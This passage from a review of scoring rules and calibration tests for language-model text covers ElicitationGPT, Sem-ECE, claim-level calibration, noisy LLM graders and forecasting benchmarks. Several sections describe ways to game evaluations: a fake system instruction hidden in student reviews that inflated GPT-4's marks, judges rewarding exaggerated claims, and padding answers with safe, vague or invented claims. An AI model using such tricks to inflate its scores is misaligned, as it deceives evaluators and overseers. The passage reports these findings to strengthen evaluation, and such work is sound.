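3. It marks the student's review as agreeing, disagreeing or silent on each point.
4. The method converts these marks into probabilities. Agreement becomes 100%, disagreement becomes 0%, and silence becomes the base rate.
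5. It applies a proper score to each point and combines the results.

Treating silence about a claim as a forecast of its base rate gives "I don't know" a definite probability. For example, a student who hasn't read a classmate's proof but knows that a quarter of the class forgot the base case believes there is a 25% chance that this proof omits it, and expresses that belief by not mentioning the base case.

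For step 5, Wu and Hartline use a V-shaped score, named after the shape of its graph. For a point with a base rate p of at most one half, it works like this:

| Review | If the point is true | If the point is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 1/2 − p/(2(1 − p)) |
| Silent | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 1/2 + p/(2(1 − p)) |

For a base rate above one half, the roles of "agrees" and "disagrees" swap. (Wu and Hartline's paper prints two of these entries the wrong way round, which would reward guessing.)

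Suppose an instructor has reviewed eight proofs by induction, and two lacked the base case. The base rate of "the base case is missing" is 25%, so p/(2(1 − p)) is 0.17:

| Student's review | Base case missing | Base case present | Average for a student who hasn't looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is missing | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Silent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Says it is present | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

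A student gains nothing by guessing. One who has read the proofs and always reports correctly averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.75. The score accounts for the base rate by giving more credit for spotting the unusual flaw than for confirming that a proof is normal.

This largely reinvents a score from 1884. For a reviewer who never stays silent, the average V-shaped score works out at

1/2 + p(H − F)

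where H is the share of true cases in which the reviewer says the point is true, and F is the share of false cases in which the reviewer says so. H − F is the formula that Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley would have averaged 0.510 under the V-shaped score, against a maximum of 0.518, while someone who always said "no tornado" would have averaged 0.500, the same as someone who said nothing.

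Wu and Hartline tried the method in three courses with 12 to 24 student reviewers each. They averaged each student's scores over the term and compared the resulting ranking with two other rankings. The version in the table averages over only the points in the two topics with the most points, to leave out easy remarks about things like length.

| Rank correlation | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
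|---|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT and instructor's marks for the reviews | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 as direct grader and instructor's marks | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT and overall course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Instructor's marks and overall course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Wu and Hartline take the higher correlation with course grades as a sign that their scores are less noisy than the instructor's. They may be right, but with so few students, gaps of 0.10 to 0.15 could easily be due to chance. This version was also the most consistent of the four they tried. The choice of language model mattered much more. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the correlation with the instructor's marks fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms course and to 0.11 in the other.

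### When the language model misreads a review

Honest reporting earns the best expected score if the language model reads every text perfectly and each student knows either the truth about a point or only its base rate. Wu and Hartline's proof is short because the method's properness follows from that of the score in step 5.

A scoring rule for text can stay proper even if the language model sometimes misreads the text. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition that, for every point and every possible review, the chance of the model misreading the student's position must be less than one half. In the example, a student who knows that the base case is missing and says so expects a score of 1 − e, where e is the probability that the model reads her as saying the opposite. Silence earns 0.5, so speaking up is better as long as e is below one half.

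Random grading errors had a worse effect on the Brier score in the earlier example, where they made reporting 86% score better than reporting 95%. A student with only three possible reports can't make such small adjustments. But the condition covers only how the model reads the student's review. Lu and colleagues assume that the model reads the instructor's reviews perfectly, reasoning that instructors usually state their opinions clearly.

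A stronger result holds for students who haven't looked at the homework. Their expected score can't exceed what they would get for "I don't know", whatever they write and however badly the language model reads it. The last column of the proof example shows this for one point. Every possible reading earns 0.5 on average, so a student gains nothing by tricking the model into a particular one.

Asking a language model directly for a mark offers no such protection. Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction telling GPT-4 to be slightly more generous to the text of student reviews. They had warned GPT-4 that reviews might contain tricks, but its average marks still rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

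The proof requires the model to read the student's review without reference to the particular instructor review used for scoring. The example prompts in Wu and Hartline's paper don't meet this requirement, because they ask whether the student gave the same reasons as the instructor. A hidden instruction to always answer "same" might therefore still work. Lu and colleagues' prompts have the model read the student's review separately.

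Later experiments suggest that the danger extends beyond fake instructions. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as judges of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The judges' marks generally agreed with human ratings better than other automatic measures did. But rewriting texts without adding information raised the judges' average marks significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge. In all three sets of peer reviews, all four judges gave higher marks to reviews whose claims had been exaggerated, for example from "a reasonable approach" to "a groundbreaking contribution". A model trained to maximise such a judge's marks would learn to overstate its confidence.

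Xu and colleagues propose a measure that splits the reference into statements and asks a language model whether the graded text supports each one. It then subtracts the support for statements from an unrelated reference, so generic text that fits both references gets no credit. Jolliffe and Jolliffe's comparison with forecasts for the wrong day works on the same principle. None of the 30 tests significantly raised the measure proposed by Xu and colleagues.

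The measure estimates mutual information, which is how much information two texts share. Rewriting a text without new knowledge of the task can't increase the true amount, but the estimate can be wrong, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its randomness can obscure the results of such tests. They also tested only a fixed set of manipulations, and a model trained against the measure might find others. The measure's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the judges. It is not a proper scoring rule, because it compares texts instead of scoring a probability against an outcome.

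### Fitting the score to instructors' marks

A proper score can still fail to reflect what people value in a review. The V-shaped version gives a remark about layout the same weight as one about a fatal error, unless the topic filter removes the layout remark. Lu and colleagues therefore fit the score to data. Each point has six possible results, one for each combination of three reports and two truths. Their program sets the six scores for every point so that the totals are as close as possible to the instructor's marks, while keeping honest reporting the best strategy.

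They used 516 student reviews from 22 assignments in two undergraduate algorithms classes. Instructors had marked the reviews from 0 to 10:

| Score | Correlation with instructor's marks | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the marks | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| Same mark for everyone | – | 3.7 |
| Unfitted, average V-shaped score | 0.29 | 9.5 |

The unfitted score had a larger squared error than giving every review the average mark. This is partly a matter of scale, since nobody had adjusted it to match instructors' habits, but a change of scale wouldn't improve its correlation of 0.29. (Wu and Hartline's correlations were higher because they averaged each student's scores over a term, which removes much of the noise.)

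The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Lu and colleagues asked for 10 to 12 points per assignment, so the program had to set at least 60 scores from an average of 23 reviews. The condition on honesty restricts those scores but still leaves plenty of room to fit noise in the data, and the paper describes no test on reviews excluded from the fitting. The result shows that a proper score can reproduce instructors' marks fairly well when fitted to them, but it is unknown whether it could predict marks for new reviews.

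The fitted scores for one assignment do look sensible. Points about correctness had a large effect, while points about clarity and structure had little.

### Writers who are partly sure

Both versions of the method assume that a writer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond its base rate. Lu and colleagues observed that the student reviews in their data fit this description. A chatbot's confidence often falls between these two states, and the V-shaped score then creates bad incentives.

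Suppose surveyors found asbestos in a quarter of similar roofs, and a chatbot assigns a 30% chance that a particular roof contains it. With the same scores as in the proof example, writing "the tiles contain asbestos" earns an expected 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.53, while silence earns 0.50. The chatbot therefore scores best by stating as fact a claim to which it assigns only a 30% chance. The same is true for any probability above the 25% base rate.

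Using the Brier score in step 5 would help by making the chatbot more cautious. With only three reports available, the best choice is the one closest to the writer's belief. The chatbot should therefore assert that there is asbestos only if it is more than 62.5% sure, deny it only if it thinks the chance is below 12.5%, and otherwise stay silent. But when it asserts that there is asbestos, the homeowner still could not tell whether it is 65% or 99% sure.

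A natural extension would have the language model translate hedges into probabilities. Lu and colleagues mention that "likely correct" could count as 70%, but they didn't test this. Properness would then depend on the translation. If the grader converts "probably" to 60% and "almost certainly" to 80%, a chatbot that is 80% sure gets its best expected score by writing "almost certainly", even if the homeowner takes that phrase to mean a different probability.

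### What the list leaves out

The method also needs reference texts for a group of similar tasks, because it gets both the list of points and the base rates from them. It suits homework well, and a surveying firm with reports on several hundred roofs could use it too. But most questions to chatbots arrive one at a time, with no reference answer and no obvious group of similar questions.

A list drawn from a small group of submissions can be incomplete. Each assignment in the two algorithms classes had only six to eight submissions, and even with eight, a flaw that affects a quarter of all proofs has a 10% chance of not appearing. Lu and colleagues also told the language model to ignore any opinion that it couldn't group with another. A reviewer who caught an unusual but fatal error in one student's proof might therefore get no credit, even if the instructor caught it too.

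Fixing the list beforehand prevents padding, but claims that aren't on the list don't affect the score, whether they are true and useful or false. A chatbot could correctly report the age of a roof and the material of its tiles, then invent a manufacturer and a product recall, and lose no points if the surveyors' reports don't mention manufacturers or recalls. To penalize invented claims, an evaluator has to extract the claims from the chatbot's text and check each one.

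## Calibration tests on free-text answers

A calibration test needs a numerical confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Ordinary text includes neither, so evaluators have to produce both. Short answers are the easiest to start with because each one makes a single claim.

### Confidence from repeated answers

An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times and see how often it gives the same answer. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use this approach in a calibration test called Sem-ECE. They collect 50 replies to each question and have a language model sort them into semantic classes, which are groups of answers with the same meaning. The largest class counts as the model's answer, and its share of the replies counts as the model's confidence. A grader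 compares the answer with a reference, and the test then computes the standard expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal bins.

If 35 of the 50 replies date a roof to 1965, in any wording, the model's answer is 1965 and its confidence is 70%. The test doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, so it works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. But the result depends on the sorting. If the sorter puts "1965" and "the mid-sixties" in separate classes, the confidence could fall by half. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At the lowest setting, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so its confidence approaches 100% whether or not the answer is correct.

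Using the same replies to pick the most common answer and to measure its share makes the confidence estimate too high, a bias economists call the winner's curse. Suppose a model dates a roof to 1965 half the time and to 1975 half the time. One date will usually lead by chance, and its share will average 62% in samples of ten replies and 56% in samples of 50.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using half the replies to pick the answer and the other half to measure its share. They average the result over ten random splits. In the example, this held-out confidence averages the correct 50%.

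Held-out confidence is better for a calibration test than confidence measured on the replies that decided the answer, although it tends to underestimate the true share of the model's most common answer. Suppose the model says 1965 in 60% of its replies and 1975 in the other 40%. If 25 replies decide the answer, 1975 wins about 15% of the time, and held-out confidence averages 57%. Confidence measured on the same 25 replies averages 62%, which is closer to the true 60%. But the grader marks whichever answer won, and 57% is the correct average share for that answer.

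With 50 replies, the correction was small. Across 15 tests (five models on three sets of questions), it lowered the ECE by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points, and by about 5 points on questions where the two leading answers were close. The fall in all 15 tests is weak evidence that held-out confidence is the better measure, because agreement mostly exceeded accuracy, so anything that reduced the confidence would have reduced the ECE.

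### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to state a percentage with its answer. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields, and PopQA asks about lesser-known people and things. The ECE columns are in percentage points:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, held-out agreement |
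|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 34% | 52 | 18 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 20 | 35 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 38 | 17 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 23% | 61 | 35 |
| | Mistral Large | 26% | 60 | 51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 10% | 68 | 45 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 46 | 44 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 79 | 52 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 7% | 73 | 58 |
| | Mistral Large | 5% | 81 | 67 |
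| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 40% | 38 | 26 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 28 | 39 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51% | 46 | 31 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 41% | 43 | 30 |
| | Mistral Large | 39% | 47 | 47 |

Held-out agreement had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 tests. Stated confidence did better in the other three, clearly for Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA and marginally for Mistral on PopQA. The comparison may be a little unfair to stated confidence, because Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident.

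Even the best figure in the table, 17 points, is poor. A model can repeat the same error every time, which produces 100% agreement on a false answer. On SimpleQA, Claude's largest class held an average of 83.5% of its replies before the held-out correction, but only 48.2% of those answers were right. The difference, 35.3 points, equals its uncorrected ECE, which can happen only if agreement exceeded accuracy in practically every bin. Mistral was right on about one in twenty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, yet its largest class probably held around 70% of the replies.

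Agreement can still be useful if answers with high agreement are right more often than those with low agreement, as Gruber and Buettner's experiments suggest for easier questions. ECE can't show this, because it doesn't measure resolution.

Like kernel scores, Sem-ECE assesses the spread of many replies rather than the single reply a user reads. Wang and colleagues present agreement among replies as an outside check on a model's self-reports. The check takes a lot of computation, since 50 replies to each SimpleQA question come to more than 200,000 per model, before any sorting or grading.

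### Long answers, claim by claim

A five-sentence biography may contain more than 20 claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Evaluators usually have one language model split the text into claims and another check each claim against a reference. They also need a confidence figure for each claim.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many ways of getting that figure. They asked five models for 500 short biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each against the subject's Wikipedia article. Each model also wrote ten more answers to every question, which supplied the evidence for most of the confidence figures:

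- Entailment: a small language model estimates, for each of the ten other answers, the probability that it supports the claim. The average is the confidence. A claim that seven answers clearly support and three don't mention would get about 70%.
- Closeness: a program draws a network that links each claim to the answers supporting it, and measures how few steps separate the claim from everything else in the network.
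- PageRank: the program follows links at random through the same network and records how often it lands on the claim.
- Stated confidence: the model chooses one of six phrases for each claim, from "no chance" (0%) to "almost certain" (100%).

The table gives the range over the five models. The last row is for a constant forecast of each model's accuracy, calculated from the share of its claims that the grader accepted.

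| Method | ECE, biographies | Brier score, biographies | ECE, science and geography | Brier score, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.10–0.15 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Closeness | 0.09–0.21 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.12–0.21 | 0.19–0.24 |
| PageRank | 0.63–0.78 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.09–0.23 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.06–0.28 | 0.19–0.28 |
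| Constant forecast | 0 | 0.16–0.23 | 0 | 0.19–0.22 |

The constant forecast scored surprisingly well. On biographies, entailment had a better Brier score than the constant for four of the five models, but a worse one for GPT-4o (0.19 against 0.16). On science and geography, no method clearly beat the constant for any model. The constant was chosen using the outcomes, but an evaluator could estimate it closely from a few hundred earlier claims.

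The scores still helped distinguish true claims from false ones, but they weren't good probabilities. On science and geography, a true claim got a higher entailment score than a false one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. PageRank, the extreme case, ranked biography claims fairly well but gave every claim a score close to zero, because it divides its visits among all the claims and answers in the network. Relabeling the scores, as with the "80%" rain forecasts that should have been 70%, would fix much of this. Bouchard and colleagues recommend the better methods for ranking and filtering claims, not for estimating probabilities.

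These figures all come from comparing the ten other answers or from asking about the claim separately, not from the wording of the answer. If a model writes that a chemist "probably" studied in Leipzig, the tests don't measure whether "probably" was the right word.

### Safe claims and vague claims

A model that chooses its own claims can lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by adding safe ones. Suppose each answer contains ten safe claims at 99% confidence and ten difficult ones at 80%. Across many answers, 99% of the safe claims and half of the difficult ones are true. The safe claims are calibrated and the difficult ones are 30 points overconfident, so the ECE is 15 points. If the model adds 80 more safe claims to each answer, the ECE drops to 3 points, although the difficult claims are as overconfident as before.

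Vague claims can go ungraded. Bouchard and colleagues had a language model label each claim objective or subjective and dropped the subjective ones, since nobody can check whether a chemist was "influential". This is reasonable, but a model can then avoid a worse score by writing more praise and fewer dates. Reporting the share of dropped claims would expose this and take almost no effort.

Using a separate baseline for each kind of claim, such as occupations, dates or awards, removes the false skill that comes from pooling them. This requires enough claims in each category, and the model can still pick the safest claims of each kind.

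A measure of informativeness goes further by giving credit only for what the model adds to the base rate. Let b be the share of similar subjects for which a claim holds, and p the model's confidence in it. The claim earns log₂(p/b) if it is true and log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b)) if it is false. This is the improvement in log score over a forecaster who knows only the base rate, in units called bits. Honest confidence still maximizes the expected score for any given claim. Here is what a calibrated model would earn on average for three claims about a roof:

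| Claim | Base rate among similar roofs | Model's confidence | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiles date from the twentieth century | 95% | 99% | 0.04 bits |
| The tiles date from the 1960s | 20% | 70% | 0.84 bits |
| The tiles date from 1965 | 2% | 20% | 0.43 bits |

The safe claim scores almost nothing, and the most precise claim, which gives the year, scores less than the one that gives the decade because the model's confidence in the year is too low. The base rate b is hard to find. A surveying firm could take it from its records, but few chatbot questions come with such records. A second language model could estimate the base rates, but this would add another source of error.

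### Counting claims that overlap

The three claims about the roof's age also overlap, so a model that made all of them would get credit three times for one piece of knowledge. Automatic splitting often creates overlaps like this. Bouchard and colleagues gave their splitter an example in which a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins is split into eight claims. Three of them are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A mistake about his role would make all three false, while a mistake about the year would affect only the last.

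Measured calibration also depends on the size of the units being graded. The grader accepted 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but only 46% of the sentences, because one unsupported detail can make it reject a whole sentence. Confidence levels that suit the claims would look much too high if an evaluator applied them to the sentences.

The best available remedy is to use the same splitter and rules for every model and have people check a sample. Two of the study's authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the original text, 13 made no sense without their context, and the splitter had missed three. That is a good result for a small sample, but it doesn't make eight the correct number of claims in the Collins sentence, so figures from studies with different splitting rules still aren't comparable.

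Claims in the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together. Gemini's biographies had about five claims per sentence. If each claim had an independent 72% chance of being true, about 20% of sentences would be entirely right, but 46% were. Some of the gap comes from claims that repeat each other, and some probably comes from the model being much more accurate about some people than others.

Correlation between verdicts in the same answer makes a test less precise than its size suggests. Five hundred biographies with 22 claims each give 11,000 verdicts, but if the correlation within a biography were 0.3, these would give only as much precision as about 1,500 independent verdicts. The evaluator can get accurate error bars by resampling whole answers instead of single claims, as Azizi and colleagues did with whole storms. These error bars are wider, and the evaluator can narrow them only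 by asking more questions.

Dependence between claims also affects the probability that a whole answer is right. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a roof dating from 1965 and 75% to its tiles containing asbestos. If the claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 53%. But if asbestos is 90% likely in a roof from 1965, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, apply this rule by having an outside language model score each claim on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the scores.

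The method uses graded answers to find a cutoff that keeps the average error rate below a chosen limit, because the scores are far from calibrated and their product can't be trusted as a probability. It then favors complete answers that pass the cutoff and abstains if there are none. On biographies and mathematics problems, it reportedly gives more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims does at the same limit. The method needs many complete answers to each question, and its guarantee applies to the average over questions, not to the probability that a particular answer is correct.

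### What the answer leaves out

Emmenegger and colleagues count an abstention as factual, as earlier work on filtering does. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid falsehoods, but it means a model could satisfy the guarantee by never answering. Claim-level calibration doesn't penalize omissions either, since a claim the model didn't make has no confidence to check.

Filtering out low-scoring claims can raise accuracy while also removing true claims. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. A typical biography went from about 22 claims, 16 of them true, to 11 claims, 10 of them true. The filter therefore removed about five false claims and six true ones, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure the loss of true claims. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the filtered text seems more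 confident because the reader can't see what the filter removed, so their software keeps the original answer and every claim's score.

To score omissions, the evaluator needs a list of what the answer should have covered. The list can come from reference texts, as in ElicitationGPT, but someone has to write them. The evaluator can avoid that work by using the model's other answers to the same question. Bouchard and colleagues found two to three times as many distinct claims across ten extra answers as in the original answer. An evaluator could grade these claims and count the true ones that the original left out. Merging the lists of claims takes about 31 extra calls to a language model per question, compared with 11 for the entailment method, and three times as many comparisons between texts. This method also misses any important fact that appears in none of the model's answers.

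### The grader as a faulty instrument

Rain gauge readings also contain errors, and meteorologists have studied how these affect scores. In *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, Ferro (2017) explains that when observations contain errors, proper scoring rules favor good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and scores change with the quality of the observations. Ferro illustrates the benefits of allowing for these errors with forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing. Ramon (2023) quantifies the error from choosing reference data arbitrarily when verifying seasonal forecasts.

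Graders of text are usually much less accurate than rain gauges. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) puts the typical accuracy of language models that check for false statements at 80 to 90%. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the claims to which it assigns 90% confidence are true. A grader that errs on 10% of both true and false claims will accept only 82% of those claims, so the model will look overconfident by 8 percentage points.

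The effect depends on which way the grader errs. Here is the share of claims that three graders would accept:

| Claims actually true | Errs on 10% of both kinds | Rejects 10% of true claims, accepts 30% of false ones | Rejects 20% of true claims, accepts 2% of false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 84% | 72% |
| 70% | 66% | 72% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| 30% | 34% | 48% | 25% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 10% |

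The first grader makes a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, with a line flatter than the diagonal on a reliability diagram. The lenient grader in the next column makes the same model look underconfident below 75% and overconfident above it, and the strict grader in the last column makes it look overconfident almost everywhere. Bouchard and colleagues' grader may have been strict, because they told it to reject any claim that wasn't in the Wikipedia article, even a true one. Finley's tornado records had the same weakness.

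To check their grader, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of the claims, and the two graders agreed on 89 to 92% of them. If their errors were independent and equally common, each grader would be wrong about 4 to 6% of the time, and claims that a calibrated model gave 90% confidence would be graded correct about 86% of the time. But agreement doesn't show that the grades are correct, because the graders also agree when both reject the same true claim.

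Graders do better on short questions with a reference answer. Mistral's 5% accuracy on one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, limits how often the grader could have accepted wrong answers. If it had accepted 10% of them, Mistral would have scored around 10% even with no right answers.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If an evaluator knows how often the grader errs, simple algebra can undo the effect. Let s be the share of true claims that the grader accepts, c the share of false claims that it rejects, and a the share of all claims that it accepts. The share that is actually true is then

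(a + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

With a = 0.82 and s = c = 0.9, this is 0.72/0.8, or 0.9. Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as graders. They estimate s and c from a sample that people have also graded, and add a confidence interval that accounts for the sample's limited size.

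Human grading is the main cost. In the example, when people check 100 true and 100 false claims, the interval is about 7 percentage points either way, however many claims the language model grades. With 180 true and 20 false claims, it shrinks to about 5 points either way, because nearly all the claims being evaluated are true and so how the language model grades true claims matters most. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a small pilot sample, about ten of each kind, and use it to decide how to divide the remaining human grading between true and false claims.

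*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a poor grader makes the correction unstable. Dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 multiplies any error in *a* by 1.25 when the grader is wrong 10% of the time, but by 5 when it is wrong 40% of the time.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, in which the evaluator takes the grader's acceptance rate on all the claims and adjusts it by the average difference between the human and machine verdicts in the checked sample. This method doesn't use s and c. If people accept 90% of the sample and the grader accepts 82%, the evaluator adds 8 percentage points to the grader's overall acceptance rate.

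This works well if the checked sample resembles the rest. Suppose instead that half the checked claims are true. The grader with 10% error rates would accept half of them, the same share as people do, so the evaluator would add no correction and report 82%. Lee and colleagues' formula would still give 90%, because it assumes only that the grader's two error rates are the same in the checked sample as in the rest.

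A grader's error rates often change with the difficulty of the cases. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction formula to accuracy figures for language-model judges on easier groups of cases, using error rates from the full, harder set. Of the 35 corrected figures, 30 exceeded 100%. For example, if 97% of some easy claims are true and the grader errs on only 2% of them, it accepts about 95%. Correcting this with the 10% error rates from harder claims gives (0.95 − 0.1)/0.8, or 106%.

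Calibration tests are especially vulnerable to differences in grading error rates, because claims held with high confidence are probably easier to grade than the others. An evaluator can estimate the error rates separately for each confidence bin, but this multiplies the human work by the number of bins. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) derives a corrected calibration error that needs only the average rate of wrong labels in each bin. It assumes that the errors are random and spread evenly over the possible labels.

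Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, build the correction into ECE by replacing each verdict with an adjusted number before averaging. For the grader that errs on 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, "true" becomes 1.125 instead of 1, and "false" becomes −0.125 instead of 0. If it accepts 82% of the claims in a bin, the average is 0.82 × 1.125 − 0.18 × 0.125, or 0.9.

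The method can also estimate error rates without any correct labels if at least three graders judge each case. Graders who are usually right agree with one another more often than they would by chance, and the evaluator can use the pattern of agreement to estimate how often each one errs. Two graders are enough if the evaluator can divide the cases into two groups with different proportions of true cases.

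The correction matters even more when developers adjust a model's confidence to match the verdicts. Hanada and Futami tested this with ordinary classifiers on four datasets with simulated labeling errors. On mortgage data, adjusting the probabilities to the faulty labels raised the true ECE from 6.4 to 11.4 points, while adjusting them to the corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. They also used photographs with real human labeling errors. Adjusting to the raw labels lowered the apparent ECE from 2.8 to 0.5 points but raised the ECE against the reference labels. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's confidence to the uncorrected verdicts of a grader with a 10% error rate would replace a correct "90%" with "82%".

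Hanada and Futami assume that graders err independently of one another and that their error rates don't depend on the model's confidence. Both assumptions are doubtful when language models grade other language models. If three graders learned the same myth from similar training data, they will all accept it, and the method will count their agreement as evidence that the myth is true. The model under test may well have learned the myth too, and may state it with high confidence. Only a check against something other than a language model, such as a laboratory result or an expert with the documents, would catch the error.

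## Training and testing models on forecasting scores

Grading is much easier when a model forecasts a dated event, such as whether US inflation will reach 4% in a given month. The question defines the event in advance, the model states a probability, and a government office later publishes the outcome. This is the use of language models most similar to rain forecasting, and evaluators can apply the Brier score without adapting it.

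### Tests on events that haven't happened yet

Testing a model on past events saves time, but the model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search tool may return an article written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that narrowly beat superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) on past questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Its developers found that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. At that rate, a system that reads 30 results per question would see at least one leak on about 39% of questions, assuming leaks are independent.

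*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids leaks by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases of figures such as stock prices and economic statistics. But evaluators have to wait for the outcomes, so a new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

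When the benchmark began, superforecasters were clearly ahead of every model. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had caught up by July 2026. Tests comparing systems with the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These tests found no statistically significant difference, but that doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good.

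The human forecasts also date from a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in that round and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and update them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in making this objection. But the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

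The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent human forecasts because it compares professionals with AI systems every season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The best systems and the best people therefore seem about level, with some doubt about who is ahead.

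Matching expert forecasters does not show that a model can add information to a market price. ForecastBench's market questions include a recent market price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used the market as the baseline. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the questions. Even so, about 75% of the entries on the leaderboard failed to beat the older price.

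The superforecasters and Cassi AI came closest to demonstrably beating the market. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill score of 0.17. Plain language models depended heavily on the market price. They typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price unchanged.

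### One model trained with five scores

Developers can also use a proper score as a reward in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of such rewards. The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The questions covered politics, economics, sports and other subjects, with outcomes 7 to 90 days after the forecast date. The events were already over, but the researchers gave the model only summaries of articles published before that date.

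For each training question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training program compared each answer's score with the average of the eight and made the above-average ones more likely. Suppose three of the forecasts are 20%, 40% and 60%, and the event happens. The 60% forecast scores best of the three, and the model shifts toward higher probabilities on similar questions. If such events happen only 40% of the time, the questions where the event doesn't happen shift it back toward lower probabilities. The program didn't rescale the rewards within each group of eight, a step that had cancelled the penalties in an earlier attempt to train models on confidence targets.

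Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of the model, each with a different strictly proper score. They used the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Beta-family scores give some decision thresholds more weight than others. One of the two emphasized low probabilities and the other those near 50%.

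| Reward | Brier score | Skill against base rate | ECE | Chance of ranking an event above a non-event | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.09 | 0.110 | 72% | 663 |
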